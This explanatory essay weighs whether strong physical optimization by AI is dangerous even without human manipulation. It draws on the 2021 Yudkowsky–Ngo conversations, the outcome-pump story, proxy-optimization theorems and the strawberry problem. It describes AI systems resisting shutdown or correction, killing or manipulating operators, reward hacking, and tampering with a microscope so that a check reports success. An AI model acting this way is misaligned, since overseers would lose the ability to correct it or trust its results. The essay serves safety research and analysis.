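# Is powerful optimization of the physical world dangerous even when no human is manipulated?

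## What exactly is being claimed?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. Researchers in the field have long disagreed about whether a system that does engineering would be dangerous even if it never manipulated anyone. Some hold that a system strong enough to build machines out of individual molecules would be hazardous because of the physical work itself. Others hold that a system does great harm mainly by deceiving, persuading or pressuring people, so an engineering system that does none of these things could be both useful and safe.

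Both camps think of such systems as doing optimization, which means searching among possible actions or designs for those whose results score high on some measure. Take a program that runs the heating in an office building, and suppose its measure is the energy bill. It tries out plans in simulation and keeps the ones with the lowest predicted bill. One plan fires the boiler earlier in the morning and sends less water to empty rooms. That plan takes a physical route: the chain of causes from the program's output to its goal runs through matter and machines, and nobody's mind changes along the way. Another plan makes the wall thermometers display two degrees more than the true temperature, so that the tenants stop asking for heat. That is a human route, because it works by changing what people believe, want or decide. It is also manipulation, since the tenants would reject it if they understood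 it. (A truthful notice about what an open window costs would take the human route without manipulating anyone.)

Now suppose the program also finds that sealing the air vents cuts the bill. The air goes bad and people fall ill, though nobody has deceived them. In an ordinary building this hardly matters, because an engineer reads the settings and rejects that one. The dispute is about strong optimization, meaning a search that can find effective plans people could not have found themselves. An engineer who could not have found a plan may also be unable to see what is wrong with it.

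### The September 2021 conversations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo discussed these arguments in a long text chat on 5 and 8 September 2021. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks alignment is extremely difficult. Ngo, a researcher, has a more hopeful and much less settled view. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated. The chat covered much besides engineering, and Yudkowsky later asked readers not to treat any one thread as his main idea, since he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions. His replies below come from that chat.

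Much of the talk concerned "pivotal acts", and its examples seem bizarre without that idea. Yudkowsky expected that once somebody built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), there would be, at best, a period of three months to two years in which only a few actors had one. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would turn its power up high enough to destroy the world. He thought somebody therefore had to use that period to carry out a pivotal act, meaning something large enough to stop everyone else. His usual example was to build self-replicating nanosystems, machines made with control over individual molecules, and use them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip on which AI systems run. He used this example to show the level of power he had in mind, and said that he did not plan to do it and that it was not even the easiest pivotal act to align.

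That level is why a discussion of engineering software keeps coming back to molecular machinery. When Ngo described AIs that lose track of what they are doing after a few days, or that lack long-term memory because nobody trained them to have it, Yudkowsky did not deny that these might be safer. He asked what anyone would do with an intelligence weakened in that way, and remarked that if a rock could save the world he could supply "a very safe rock". Ngo thought the framing "builds in doom by default" but agreed to argue within it. A reader who rejects the idea of pivotal acts can still use the example, because it shows how powerful a search the two men were discussing. But if the world can get by with much weaker engineering systems, the hazards of the strongest ones are a reason not to build them, and whether they could be made safe matters less.

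Ngo's candidate for a pivotal act was to have an AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky objected that this was more dangerous than engineering nanosystems. He hoped that humanity, if it survived at all, would do so by running a superintelligence only in that "lethally dangerous, but still less dangerous" domain. Solving alignment would require writing AI code and modelling human psychology "in tremendous detail", both of which he considered worse. He ranked proving machine-checkable theorems as the least dangerous domain. He thought science done only on data that the AI had no hand in producing was more dangerous than mathematics but maybe less dangerous than science with experiments. When Ngo suggested using AI to produce arguments strong enough to make world leaders slow down, Yudkowsky called that superhuman manipulation and "just about the worst domain to try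 to align".

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Yudkowsky argues that powerful physical optimization is dangerous even when no human is manipulated, but he also ranks work on human minds as more dangerous than work on nanosystems. An advocate of keeping engineering systems away from people could cite that ranking in support. It doesn't show that such systems are safe, though, because Yudkowsky expects both kinds of work to be lethal by default. The ranking is also his judgement, and he gave no measurement or derivation for it.

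### The 99% question

On 8 September Ngo considered a planner that only writes plans for people to carry out. He suggested that part of the work of finding such a plan cooperates with the people who will execute it, and part works against them. He granted that these parts do not differ in kind and that nobody could cleanly separate them, but he thought one might be much larger than the other. Yudkowsky answered that the line between them was sharp only in Ngo's picture of the machine. He argued that an "outcome pump", an imaginary mindless device that outputs whatever leads to the goal, has no separate category for manipulating its operators, only outputs and their consequences.

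Ngo then set aside the limit of unbounded capability and considered systems just good enough to do research that humans cannot. He asked whether training could tilt them towards spending 99% of their time on the technical problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. His question did not require the AI to recognise the two categories. They could be a rough split that emerges from training, as moving about and thinking are roughly separate activities for humans.

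Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs nanosystems is lethal if it spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. For the system not to be lethal, that share would have to be so small that it never completes the thought.

Yudkowsky's reply is strong, but it answers a slightly different question from the one Ngo asked. Ngo was asking about 1% spent on manipulating people, whereas Yudkowsky describes 1% spent on killing them, which a designer of nanosystems might do without changing anyone's mind first. His answer therefore fits the physical route just as well as the human route Ngo asked about, and neither man remarked on the change.

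Yudkowsky seems right about the use of percentages. Whether a system finishes a harmful plan depends on the total amount of thought that goes into it, not on the share. If a system did the equivalent of a thousand years of engineering thought (an invented figure), 1% would be ten years. But the reply also assumes that the remaining 1% consists of thoughts about killing. Training might instead leave behind a mild habit of making plans sound attractive to the people who read them, and this argument doesn't show that 1% of that would be lethal. Ngo more or less wanted to know which of the two training would leave behind.

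Two days later, Ngo summarized Yudkowsky as holding that no training regime produces the 99-to-1 split. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he was claiming only that the regimes people come up with first, in the short time before somebody else destroys the world, will not produce it. He also said several times that very little is impossible in the space of minds one could design, so showing that a safe nanosystem designer is conceivable does not refute his claim.

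The exchange went on for months. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo (2021) set out his own case, with Yudkowsky's comments in the margin. Ngo ended up raising his estimate of AI risk, but only after losing some of his optimism about governance, and Yudkowsky's arguments about planning had convinced him less than he expected. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, then drafted a summary of both sides for his newsletter. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Shah and Yudkowsky (2022) argued over the summary's wording before moving on to their own disagreements. Shah had referred to Yudkowsky's "main argument" in the draft, but the published version (Shah, 2022) refers to Yudkowsky's argument "in this dialogue".

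### Three claims

The talk of nanosystems, operators and percentages runs together three claims that call for different evidence. They are easier to keep apart with names.

- Direct hazard: strong optimization of the physical world can do catastrophic harm through matter and machines alone.
- Spillover: training that produces the ability to do such work also produces the ability to manipulate people.
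- Rerouting: if someone closes the human route, the search reaches its goal by some other route that may be just as harmful.

The direct hazard claim is the one Yudkowsky pressed hardest on Shah. When the draft summary called it plausible that AI systems could safely do better alignment research, he objected that such systems are "dangerous in virtue of the lethally powerful work they are doing", however they happen to do it. He had told Ngo something similar with the help of the paperclip maximizer, a stock example of an AI that wants nothing but more paperclips. That nanomachines which kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips is, he said, a fact about reality, and any strong enough search can run into it. Shah agreed that powerful planning is frightening but only, as Shah and Yudkowsky record, to the extent that it serves a bad goal, and he thought a good enough goal might come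 without much effort. The two positions are closer than they look. Yudkowsky does not think that every nanosystem design kills people. He told Ngo that a powerful plan is very dangerous if it is not heading exactly where its users hoped. "Hazardous in itself" therefore has to mean that the harm needs no deceived human in the chain. It cannot mean that a good aim would make no difference. (Misuse is a separate worry. Ngo pointed out that plenty of people would willingly use narrow AI for things that could destroy the world.)

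The claim of direct hazard would be stronger if searches with no contact with people and no model of them still found harmful designs for harmless-sounding goals, and found them more often as the searches became more powerful. Evidence from physics and engineering that a short series of steps leads from a design to very large-scale effects would also support it. The claim would be much weaker if harmful designs were rare among the high-scoring ones and easy to exclude. It would also be weaker if work on that scale always needed the continuing, informed consent of laboratories, suppliers and staff, because the system would then have to win people over and the danger would again depend on influencing them.

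Spillover is a claim about what training produces, so it is the most open to experiment. Yudkowsky asked whether an AI could be good only at designing nanosystems, without also being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. He answered "Perhaps, but not by default", and compared it to building a driver of red cars that cannot drive blue ones. Ngo proposed testing how much extra reward the nanoengineer gets from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at nanoengineering. If it gets almost none, there is little pressure in training to build up a model of people. Yudkowsky did not accept the test. He said evolution rewarded humans for chipping handaxes and scheming against each other, not for building nuclear power plants, yet the same genes made them able to build reactors.

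That is a fair objection to reading too much into a low score, but the test can also be run the other way. Someone could train a system on engineering alone until it was very good, then measure how well it predicts and influences people. Spillover would look more likely if that ability rose along with engineering skill, and less likely if it stayed flat. The evidence in 2021 was mixed. Ngo pointed to chess, Go and protein folding, where programs had matched or passed human performance without generalizing to anything else. Yudkowsky could point to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was more general than he had argued such systems would be, though Ngo read the same model as evidence that reasoning can come without much agency. The narrow successes may also be weak evidence about powerful optimization of the physical world. In his comments on Ngo's write-up, Yudkowsky was "pretty fine"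 with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before the world ends, but less so with one designing molecular machinery, which he called a different order of problem.

Yudkowsky's claims rest on an abstract idea of planning he calls consequentialism, the search for actions that lead to chosen outcomes, and he admitted that he had trouble explaining it. To tell whether it was a crisp idea or an evocative metaphor, Ngo also wanted evidence that no single experiment gives, namely impressive predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky replied that this treats the idea like Newton's theory of gravity when it is more like probability theory, whose acceptance doesn't rest on predicting a planet. He has a point about the bare statement that a plan which reliably hits its target must correct for obstacles, since that is close to true by definition. But Ngo was right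 to ask for predictions about spillover, because it is an empirical question what gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, will produce when someone trains a system to do engineering.

The September conversations don't state the rerouting claim directly. The closest they come is in Soares's notes of 12 September, which compare a working plan to a laser beam that needs ways to refocus in fog and get around mirrors to hit a small, distant target. In this comparison, people who try to shut the system down are more fog, but the builders want the plan to overcome every obstacle except them. A non-manipulation constraint, meaning any rule, training method or objective intended to keep a system from manipulating people, could be another such obstacle.

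The effect of a rule against manipulation depends on the system's next-best plan. If a heating program is forbidden to falsify the thermometers, it might time the boiler better, which costs a little money, or it might seal the vents and poison people. An experiment would give the same system the same goal with and without the rule, and count the physically harmful plans in each case at several strengths of search. If rerouting is correct, the count goes up when the rule is added. If the constrained system simply does worse at its task or settles for a harmless plan, the claim fails for that task. Rerouting also requires direct hazard to be true, since there must be a harmful physical plan to turn to. And the system must be able to manipulate people, because otherwise the rule excludes nothing. A system could gain that ability through spillover, or its builders could train it in directly.

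In his reply to Yudkowsky, Shah treated all of this as a matter of degree. He wrote that many safeguards raise the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal, even though they don't solve it, and he thought there was a real chance that they hold up to the level a pivotal act requires. Yudkowsky had already told Ngo why he doubted that an AI could be capable enough for a pivotal act and still be below the fatal level. If an act that saves the world did not take superintelligence, he argued, people could do it now, and he knew of no such act.

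## How can a physical goal do harm when nobody is manipulated?

An example supports the direct hazard claim only if it ends badly without anyone being deceived. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an outcome pump, which cannot deceive anyone because it has no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. Suppose a coin flip has a 99% chance of a reset if it lands heads and 1% if it lands tails. Heads then avoids a reset one time in a hundred and tails 99 times in a hundred, so a fair coin comes up tails at odds of 99 to 1. The pump only makes some futures more likely than others, without breaking any law of physics or having any knowledge of coins.

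In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their elderly mother trapped inside. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user picks out her body from a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes, which kills her and throws her body into the air. This outcome scores very well because her body is moving quickly away from the centre.

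The pump also has a regret button, and every wish automatically includes a near-certain reset if the user presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them. The button only makes futures in which nobody presses it more likely, whether because the wish went well or because the user is dead. It therefore isn't the safeguard it appears to be, and human oversight fails by purely physical means.

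Adding conditions to the wish doesn't help much. If the user rules out futures in which the building's materials scatter too widely, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky explains that people never even consider plans they would find appalling, so "get my mother out" seems a much safer wish than it is. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In a note of May 2024 he added that the essay is about how much information the goal itself has to contain, not about what an AI would fail to understand. A system could correctly predict that the user would hate the explosion, but the prediction would make no difference unless something in the goal depended on it.

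### Corrections inside the plan

Real systems have no time machine and must get their results through plans. In the notes that Ngo and Yudkowsky published with their first conversation, Soares argued that the danger is in the plan itself, whatever produced it. He asked the reader to imagine receiving a plan for a start-up that is supposed to make its founder rich and admired. The plan may be bad, but if it succeeds almost every time, whatever obstacles come up, it must include ways to notice when things go off course and correct them. Any plan that reliably produces a narrow range of outcomes needs such corrections, and its reliability doesn't show whether people would like those outcomes.

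Soares compared a working plan to a laser because its actions support each other, much as the photons in a laser travel in step. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples, then two apples for four oranges, loses an orange because its steps work against each other. Soares thought that a plan for saving the world written by GPT-3 would ignore circumstances, call for impossible actions and undo its own steps. Training that removes these faults makes a plan's actions work together better, but the plan could still serve any goal.

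The trouble comes when people interfere, because a shutdown or a change of aims gets in the way of such a plan, just as fog or a mirror would. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy and went further, saying that accepting correction runs against the nature of a powerful planner and isn't just a missing feature. He said people at a workshop had spent several days trying to describe a system that lets people switch it off without steering them into doing so, and that every proposal had failed. That is some evidence that the problem is hard, though it comes from one group's account of its own attempts.

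Soares's start-up example isn't purely physical, because its corrections include working out competitors' psychology and exploiting their weak points. A heating program is a clearer physical example. Suppose it keeps a room at 21 degrees by sending more hot water whenever the temperature drops. If a tenant finds the room stuffy and opens a window, the program sends more hot water, just as it would if the weather had turned cold. It has no model of tenants, but it works against this one because it responds to the temperature and not to the reason for the change.

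If the tenant pulls out the plug, though, the program stops, because nobody gave it a correction for that. Simple corrections therefore resist human interference only when it affects something the plan measures and can act on. A planner that invents new corrections as it goes could resist much more. Soares's argument also depends on the claim that very hard targets require such planners. He guessed that Ngo might accept the rest of the argument and conclude that people should try to save the world without lasers. Soares expected the AI of the time, which he thought relied on vast numbers of shallow patterns, to be too weak either to save the world or to destroy it. He also didn't think it would help to have people re-evaluate the plan at every step, because he counted the people and the AI together as one plan, which still has the same property if it works.

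### What the score leaves out

Soares's argument doesn't explain why a plan's target would be harmful in the first place. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives one possible reason, that a designer can list only some of the things people care about. The paper describes the world by L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something a human values. The human's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises, and so does a constraint function C. Only states in which C is zero or less are possible, so when resources are fully in use, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

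The human gives a robot a proxy for U that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L, and that increases with each of those J attributes. The robot changes the world continuously within the resource limit and eventually maximizes the proxy.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would go up, so the state could not have been final.

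In an invented example, a chemical plant has ten units of resource to divide between throughput t, the amount it produces, and containment c, which keeps toxic material inside. The plant's true value to its owners is √t + √c, but they score its control system on √t alone. The plant starts with four units on each and two idle.

| Stage | t | c | Idle units | Score (√t) | True value (√t + √c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
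| Start | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Idle units go to throughput | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| Two units come out of containment | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| Another unit comes out | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| No containment left | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The score rises at every stage, but the true value rises only at first, while the system uses idle resources, and then falls as containment disappears. At nine units of throughput, the owners are back where they started. Beyond that, every gain in the score leaves them worse off than if they had never switched the system on. Early results are therefore a poor guide, because the first change the owners see is a real improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a simulated content recommender with four attributes, regardless of which two the proxy included.

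Nobody in the plant has deceived anybody, and the containment gauge could be accurate throughout. But the theorem also assumes that the human does nothing after choosing the proxy. In a real plant, an operator might see the gauge drop to three and step in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that letting the human replace the proxy at intervals can produce value where a fixed proxy would destroy it. So for the harm to reach its full extent without manipulation, people must fail to notice the loss, notice it too late, or face a plan that corrects for their attempts to stop it.

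The first theorem doesn't determine how bad the final state is. In the plant it is about 21% worse than the start, which is a loss but hardly a catastrophe. A second theorem gives a condition for unlimited losses. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility at least u must be compact, which roughly means that it has no missing edges and doesn't stretch to infinity. If this condition holds, then however low a level we choose, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below it, provided that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

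The plant's value stops falling at 3.16, because containment cannot go below zero and the square root of zero is zero. If the true value were instead the sum of the natural logarithms of t and c, the plant's starting value would be 2.77. With 0.001 units of containment left and the rest on throughput, the value would be −4.61, and it would fall without limit as containment approached zero. Logarithms might suit a plant whose leak could kill a town, while square roots might suit one whose leak would ruin some stock. Mathematics alone can't determine which function is right, so anyone claiming that physical optimization is catastrophic still needs facts about what the system handles.

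### Goals that end, fuller goals and weaker searches

The first theorem relies on a proxy that can always improve. Suppose the owners instead ask only for a throughput of at least six. The system can reach that with the two idle units and has no reason to take any from containment. With a target of nine, it must take three units from containment, and the owners gain nothing. So in this example, a goal that can be finished removes the pressure on containment, as long as the target is modest. But it doesn't protect containment directly. A plant with six units on throughput, none on containment and four idle also meets the target, and it gets the same score as a plant that keeps those four units on containment.

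Uncertainty brings back some of the pressure to keep increasing throughput. Suppose actual throughput varies around t in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and the system maximizes the probability of reaching six. That probability is 50% with t at six, about 98% at eight, and about 99.997% at ten. Each extra unit makes success slightly more certain, so the system removes all containment, even though the goal sounded finite. A finite goal is much safer if it also specifies how much confidence is enough. If the owners ask for only 95% confidence, the system can stop at about 7.6 units, which leaves a true value of roughly 4.30.

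Another remedy is to include containment in the score. If the system maximizes √t + √c, it gives five units to each and reaches 4.47, the highest possible value. But if the score is √t + 0.1√c, the system puts only about a tenth of a unit into containment, and the true value is 3.46. Requiring at least four units of containment would do better than that, giving 4.45 without anyone having to set the weights. This works because the owners know which variable is in danger. If the plant also drains a river that nobody thought to include, the theorem applies to the river instead.

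Rewarding something useful too much can be as harmful as rewarding it too little. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a system that can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else, or go on to the terminal goal, which is what people want. Reaching the terminal goal gives a large reward M but then leaves the system in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the proxy reward is even M/20 for each step spent at the instrumental goal, the system gets the most reward by staying there. For illustration, if M is 100 and each visit to the terminal goal takes a thousand steps, pursuing the terminal goal earns about 0.1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5. The failure comes from rewarding the instrumental goal directly, even though that goal does matter. Similarly, a factory that gets a small bonus for every spare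 part in stock could fill its yard and ship nothing.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure how much a designer has specified by the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about what the designer really wants. Choosing a proxy takes a message at least that long, whether computer code or a set of human ratings. They argue that for a sufficiently capable system with a fixed, outcome-based objective, a safe proxy would need an impractically large number of bits. Their argument is a more careful version of Yudkowsky's remark about wishes and morality, and it depends on certain conditions.

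The conditions depend on comparing two cases. In the first, a system acts without knowing anything about the world or the designer's wishes, like a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. In the second, a highly capable system knows the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal unrelated to those wishes. Marklund and colleagues assume that the second case is usually far worse, since the system would rearrange the world into something people may not recognise. They count a result as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two cases. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. It would need competence to do serious harm, because an agent acting at random is unlikely even to get a code change accepted.

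The assumption seems reasonable for a system that can remake the world, but much less so for one that can only adjust a few valves, where even an arbitrary goal may leave nearly everything people care about unaffected. The model also lets a system choose any action, including manipulating people, so it supports the general worry about powerful optimization but doesn't separate harm done by physical means from harm done through manipulation. Marklund and colleagues themselves note that most examples of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the system's score) in earlier research were benign.

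They also find that limiting capability by the right amount prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results. In the plant, for example, a search that shifts only two units reaches 4.45 and stops before it does any damage. Knowing where to stop is hard, because someone who could locate that point exactly would probably know enough about containment to include it in the score.

The outcome pump is also less dangerous with gentler settings. Suppose that, without the pump, firefighters have a one in ten chance of carrying the mother thirty metres away, and an explosion has a one in a million chance of throwing her a hundred metres. If the user accepts any distance over twenty metres equally, the rescue remains 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. But Yudkowsky's user rewarded every extra metre. If each further ten metres makes the pump ten times as likely to keep a future, the explosion's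 odds relative to the rescue rise by a factor of ten million, making it a hundred times as likely as the rescue. The disaster in the story comes from combining a bad measure with a very strong preference for high scores on it.

The gentler setting works only because rescue was already fairly likely. If the firefighters had a one in a billion chance of reaching her, the explosion would be a thousand times as likely as the rescue, even with the simple twenty-metre rule. This matters because strong optimization is meant to achieve things that people could not have achieved themselves. When ordinary engineers can nearly manage a task, most ways of doing it may look like ordinary engineering, but nobody knows what most successful methods look like for a task far beyond them.

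Designers could also judge a system's actions directly instead of scoring outcomes, for instance by training it to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues say their result doesn't cover such systems, but they point out that people want superintelligence mainly for things nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer, where there are no human actions to imitate. Yudkowsky had made a related point to Ngo, that a system given exact rules for every situation instead of a goal would need an unmanageable number of them to work as well.

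### Does "consequentialism" predict anything?

The plant example specifies its score, variables and search. The idea of consequentialism in the 2021 conversations is much looser, and Ngo doubted that it was defined well enough to predict how real AI systems would behave. In an exchange that Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce, Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo should be asking how anyone knows that real systems come close to the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first had to ask whether the abstraction made sense. He compared a prediction from Yudkowsky's consequentialism to one from the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity. He thought both ideas were too vague to give reliable predictions outside very special cases.

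Ngo was drawing on an earlier conversation with Yudkowsky about recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI would become powerful by repeatedly improving itself. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied on this idea too heavily, since deep learning had then produced powerful systems without it. Yudkowsky replied that something else had happened first, which didn't show his argument was false. Ngo said the argument for extinction then needs the extra premise that nothing else will happen first to make consequentialism less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed that such premises should be stated openly, but he didn't think a surprise was more likely in this area than in others.

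In the same conversation, Ngo asked for successful predictions. Yudkowsky offered the plain ones that people want some things more than others and act in ways they expect will get them what they want. He also pointed out that creatures evolved to run around the savannah had gone to the moon. Ngo objected that almost any theory can be made to match what is already known, and that very clever people have badly misjudged how well their theories fitted old data. Yudkowsky said that the only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and human beings, are already familiar. He argued that people who refuse to reason from them will end up relying on theories they haven't stated. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and walks that way, with less confidence than a map would give. Ngo thought that having only two examples made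 the lack of successful predictions more serious.

Ngo's objection to the word "consequentialism" does little to weaken the plant example, which never uses it. The objection matters more when the argument is extended from that example to a trained neural network. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot maximizes its proxy, and Marklund and colleagues assume that the system picks the best available course of action. Yudkowsky relies on "consequentialism" to explain why he expects training to produce something close to that.

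One of Yudkowsky's examples comes close to the rerouting claim. He said that if someone wants money and a regulation stops them from making it one way, the theory predicts that they will look for another way that gets around the regulation. Many people do, but others obey the rule and earn less, and the theory as he stated it doesn't predict how many will do each. An engineer would need to know that proportion to decide whether to trust a constrained system.

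## What would copying an object exactly require?

Yudkowsky's standard example of hard physical work is the strawberry problem. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), the transcript of a podcast interview, he says that this single task contains almost all the difficulty of alignment: "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level." He picked it because it is clearly physically possible but hard enough to force an AI to invent its own biotechnology. It also doesn't sound like a deep moral question. He guessed that getting the two strawberries onto a plate without destroying the universe is 90% of the work, if not 99%.

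In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares adds that the AI must "then do nothing else", and explains the purpose of each part of the task. Copying at the cellular level requires a capable AI. Getting it to copy a strawberry rather than do something else shows that its builders can direct it. If it then does nothing else, it is either corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, or very well aligned with what people intuitively mean by inaction.

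A system that produces two mismatched strawberries has failed, but not in a worrying way. A failure is worrying when the system can make an exact copy but does something else or doesn't stop.

### How alike is "identical"?

Yudkowsky's sentence gives no measurements. A reasonable reading is that every cell in one strawberry has a counterpart in the other, of the same type, about the same shape and in the same place. Shared genes aren't enough. Growers clone strawberry plants by rooting a parent plant's runners, and the fruit still varies in shape and size.

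Copying a strawberry molecule for molecule would be far harder. A 20-gram strawberry contains roughly 18 grams of water, or about 6 × 10²³ molecules. Each one drifts its own width in a few trillionths of a second, so two strawberries that matched exactly would stop matching almost at once. Freezing would slow the drift, but ice crystals would burst many of the cells.

The no-cloning theorem rules out a perfect copier for unknown quantum states. Take a particle that can be "up", "down" or a combination of both. Suppose a copier turns an up particle and a blank one into two ups, and a down particle and a blank one into two downs. Quantum mechanics is linear, so if the original is an equal combination of up and down, the copier must output an equal combination of "both up" and "both down". Measurements on that pair in the up-down direction always agree. The copier has failed, because measurements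 on two true copies would be independent and disagree half the time. Measuring the original first doesn't help, because one measurement gives only "up" or "down" and destroys the combination.

So anyone copying an existing object must accept some tolerance. But the theorem allows two objects to be prepared in the same known state, and Yudkowsky asks for two strawberries that match each other, which need not match any original. This doesn't help match warm, wet fruit at the quantum level, but it matters for the engineering because a system could build both strawberries from a single design without scanning a real one.

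The words "but not molecular" also make the task safer. If the goal were to make the strawberries as alike as possible, a system could always improve the match by moving another molecule.

### From a scan to a living fruit

Copying the strawberry exactly would mean reproducing about a hundred million cells, if it has a volume of 20 cubic centimetres and its cells average 60 micrometres across. This estimate is rough because flesh cells vary a lot in size. An average of 100 micrometres would give 20 million cells, and an average of 30 micrometres would give over 700 million.

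A map of the strawberry with one byte per cubic micrometre would take up 20 terabytes, which fits on a large hard drive. Collecting the data is harder. At the European Synchrotron in Grenoble, researchers use X-rays to scan whole preserved human organs at a resolution of about 20 micrometres, and selected regions at around one micrometre. At the coarser setting, a strawberry cell would be three pixels wide. Electron microscopes show far more detail but destroy the sample. The MICrONS project, which published its map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 2025, cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices and recorded some 200,000 cells in 1.6 petabytes of data. A strawberry is about 20,000 times as large, so mapping it in the same detail would take 32,000 petabytes. The task needs far less detail than that, and scanning a fruit adds little danger of its own.

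Building one is much further from current practice. Bioprinters typically squeeze out a gel with living cells scattered through it, rather than putting each cell in an assigned place. Thick tissue is especially hard to keep alive because cells far from oxygen and nutrients die. In 2025 Mark Skylar-Scott, Alison Marsden and colleagues at Stanford University reported that they had printed a thick ring of gel and human kidney cells with 25 channels, and that pumping fluid through the channels kept many of the nearby cells alive. This is progress in keeping printed tissue alive, but it doesn't make two pieces of tissue match cell by cell.

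The equipment needed to assemble the cells could introduce hazards. A machine that places one cell per second would need more than three years to place a hundred million cells, and the first cells would die long before it finished. A thousand such machines would take about 28 hours. Even for one plate of strawberries, the system therefore has a reason to use a great many machines, and perhaps machines that build more machines. Equipment that assembles living tissue to order could also make things other than strawberries. In a more extreme version from Yudkowsky's interview, the AI finds it convenient to build more superintelligences to help with the work. None of this requires anyone to believe anything false. Confining the system to a laboratory with a fixed stock of equipment and no way to order more would rule out the cruder versions, unless the system could make what it needed from the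 materials inside.

Both strawberries must then survive long enough to reach the plate. Their cells keep using up sugar and dying at slightly different rates, so the pair can match only for a limited time. The system has to control temperature, moisture and mould, and prevent interruptions. A power cut or an operator switching off the equipment would ruin a half-finished strawberry. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) makes the strong claim that an AI with any goal at all will look for ways to avoid being shut down. For the strawberries, a backup battery and a locked door might be enough to prevent interruptions without changing anyone's mind.

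### Being sure of the match

A system that has made the pair could keep checking it forever. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the strawberries differ somewhere, and each inspection would catch a difference nine times out of ten. One clean inspection lowers the chance of a hidden difference to about 0.1%, and three lower it to about 0.001%. The chance never reaches zero, so a system scored on the probability of success has the same reason to keep going as the one in the chemical plant. Yudkowsky imagined giant fortresses around the strawberries, built to maximize the probability that they are on the plate. If the goal required only a 99.8% chance of success, the system could stop after one clean inspection.

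Extra inspections help only if the microscope works. If the score depends on the microscope's output, altering the microscope may be the easiest way to score a perfect match. Anyone who reads the output will be misled, but the plan doesn't depend on their believing it, so this is still a physical route to a high score.

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described one way to catch such tampering in *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022). The game of life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across it. In his example, scientists who know nothing about gliders see only the readings of two sensors, A and B, placed 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would follow exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001%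 of time steps. The scientists see this pattern on 0.01% of time steps, a hundred times as often.

The scientists train a model to predict the sensor readings, then search inside it for the reason for the excess. The reason is that a glider sometimes forms and nothing gets in its way. When the pattern appears again, they check whether both events happened in the model. If not, the pattern had some other cause, such as coincidence or tampering.

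Strawberries can replace gliders as the example. Their red colour, seeds, shape and flavour usually occur together because real strawberries cause them all, whereas a convincing fake or a doctored camera produces the same observations in another way. Christiano thinks a successful method should be able to determine whether a plan puts a real strawberry on a particular plate, even if no human would notice a fake. He thinks defining "identical down to the cellular level" is more complicated and less interesting, but still possible.

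The method has trouble with real objects that have odd origins. A glider may come from a "glider gun", a larger pattern that keeps producing gliders, and the basic method would flag it as an anomaly. It would probably also flag a strawberry assembled by machines, since that strawberry never grew on a plant. Christiano suggested looking for the latest common cause of the observations, so that the object's earlier history doesn't matter, but he wasn't sure this would work. Even a perfect strawberry detector wouldn't limit how the AI delivers the strawberry. Christiano says his approach should still work if the AI has to fight a complicated military campaign to protect a convoy carrying the last surviving strawberry, so the approach could confirm that the strawberry is real without ruling out the war.

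### Is doing nothing a fair test?

Readers of Soares's post objected that "nothing else" has no clear boundary. The atoms for the strawberries have to come from somewhere, and even an AI that did all its research in simulation would use energy. One commenter replied that the phrase means the AI shouldn't steer the large-scale state of the world or directly change it much. People could put the necessary resources in a room, or a football stadium if the AI needed more space, and ask it to do the job without large effects outside that space.

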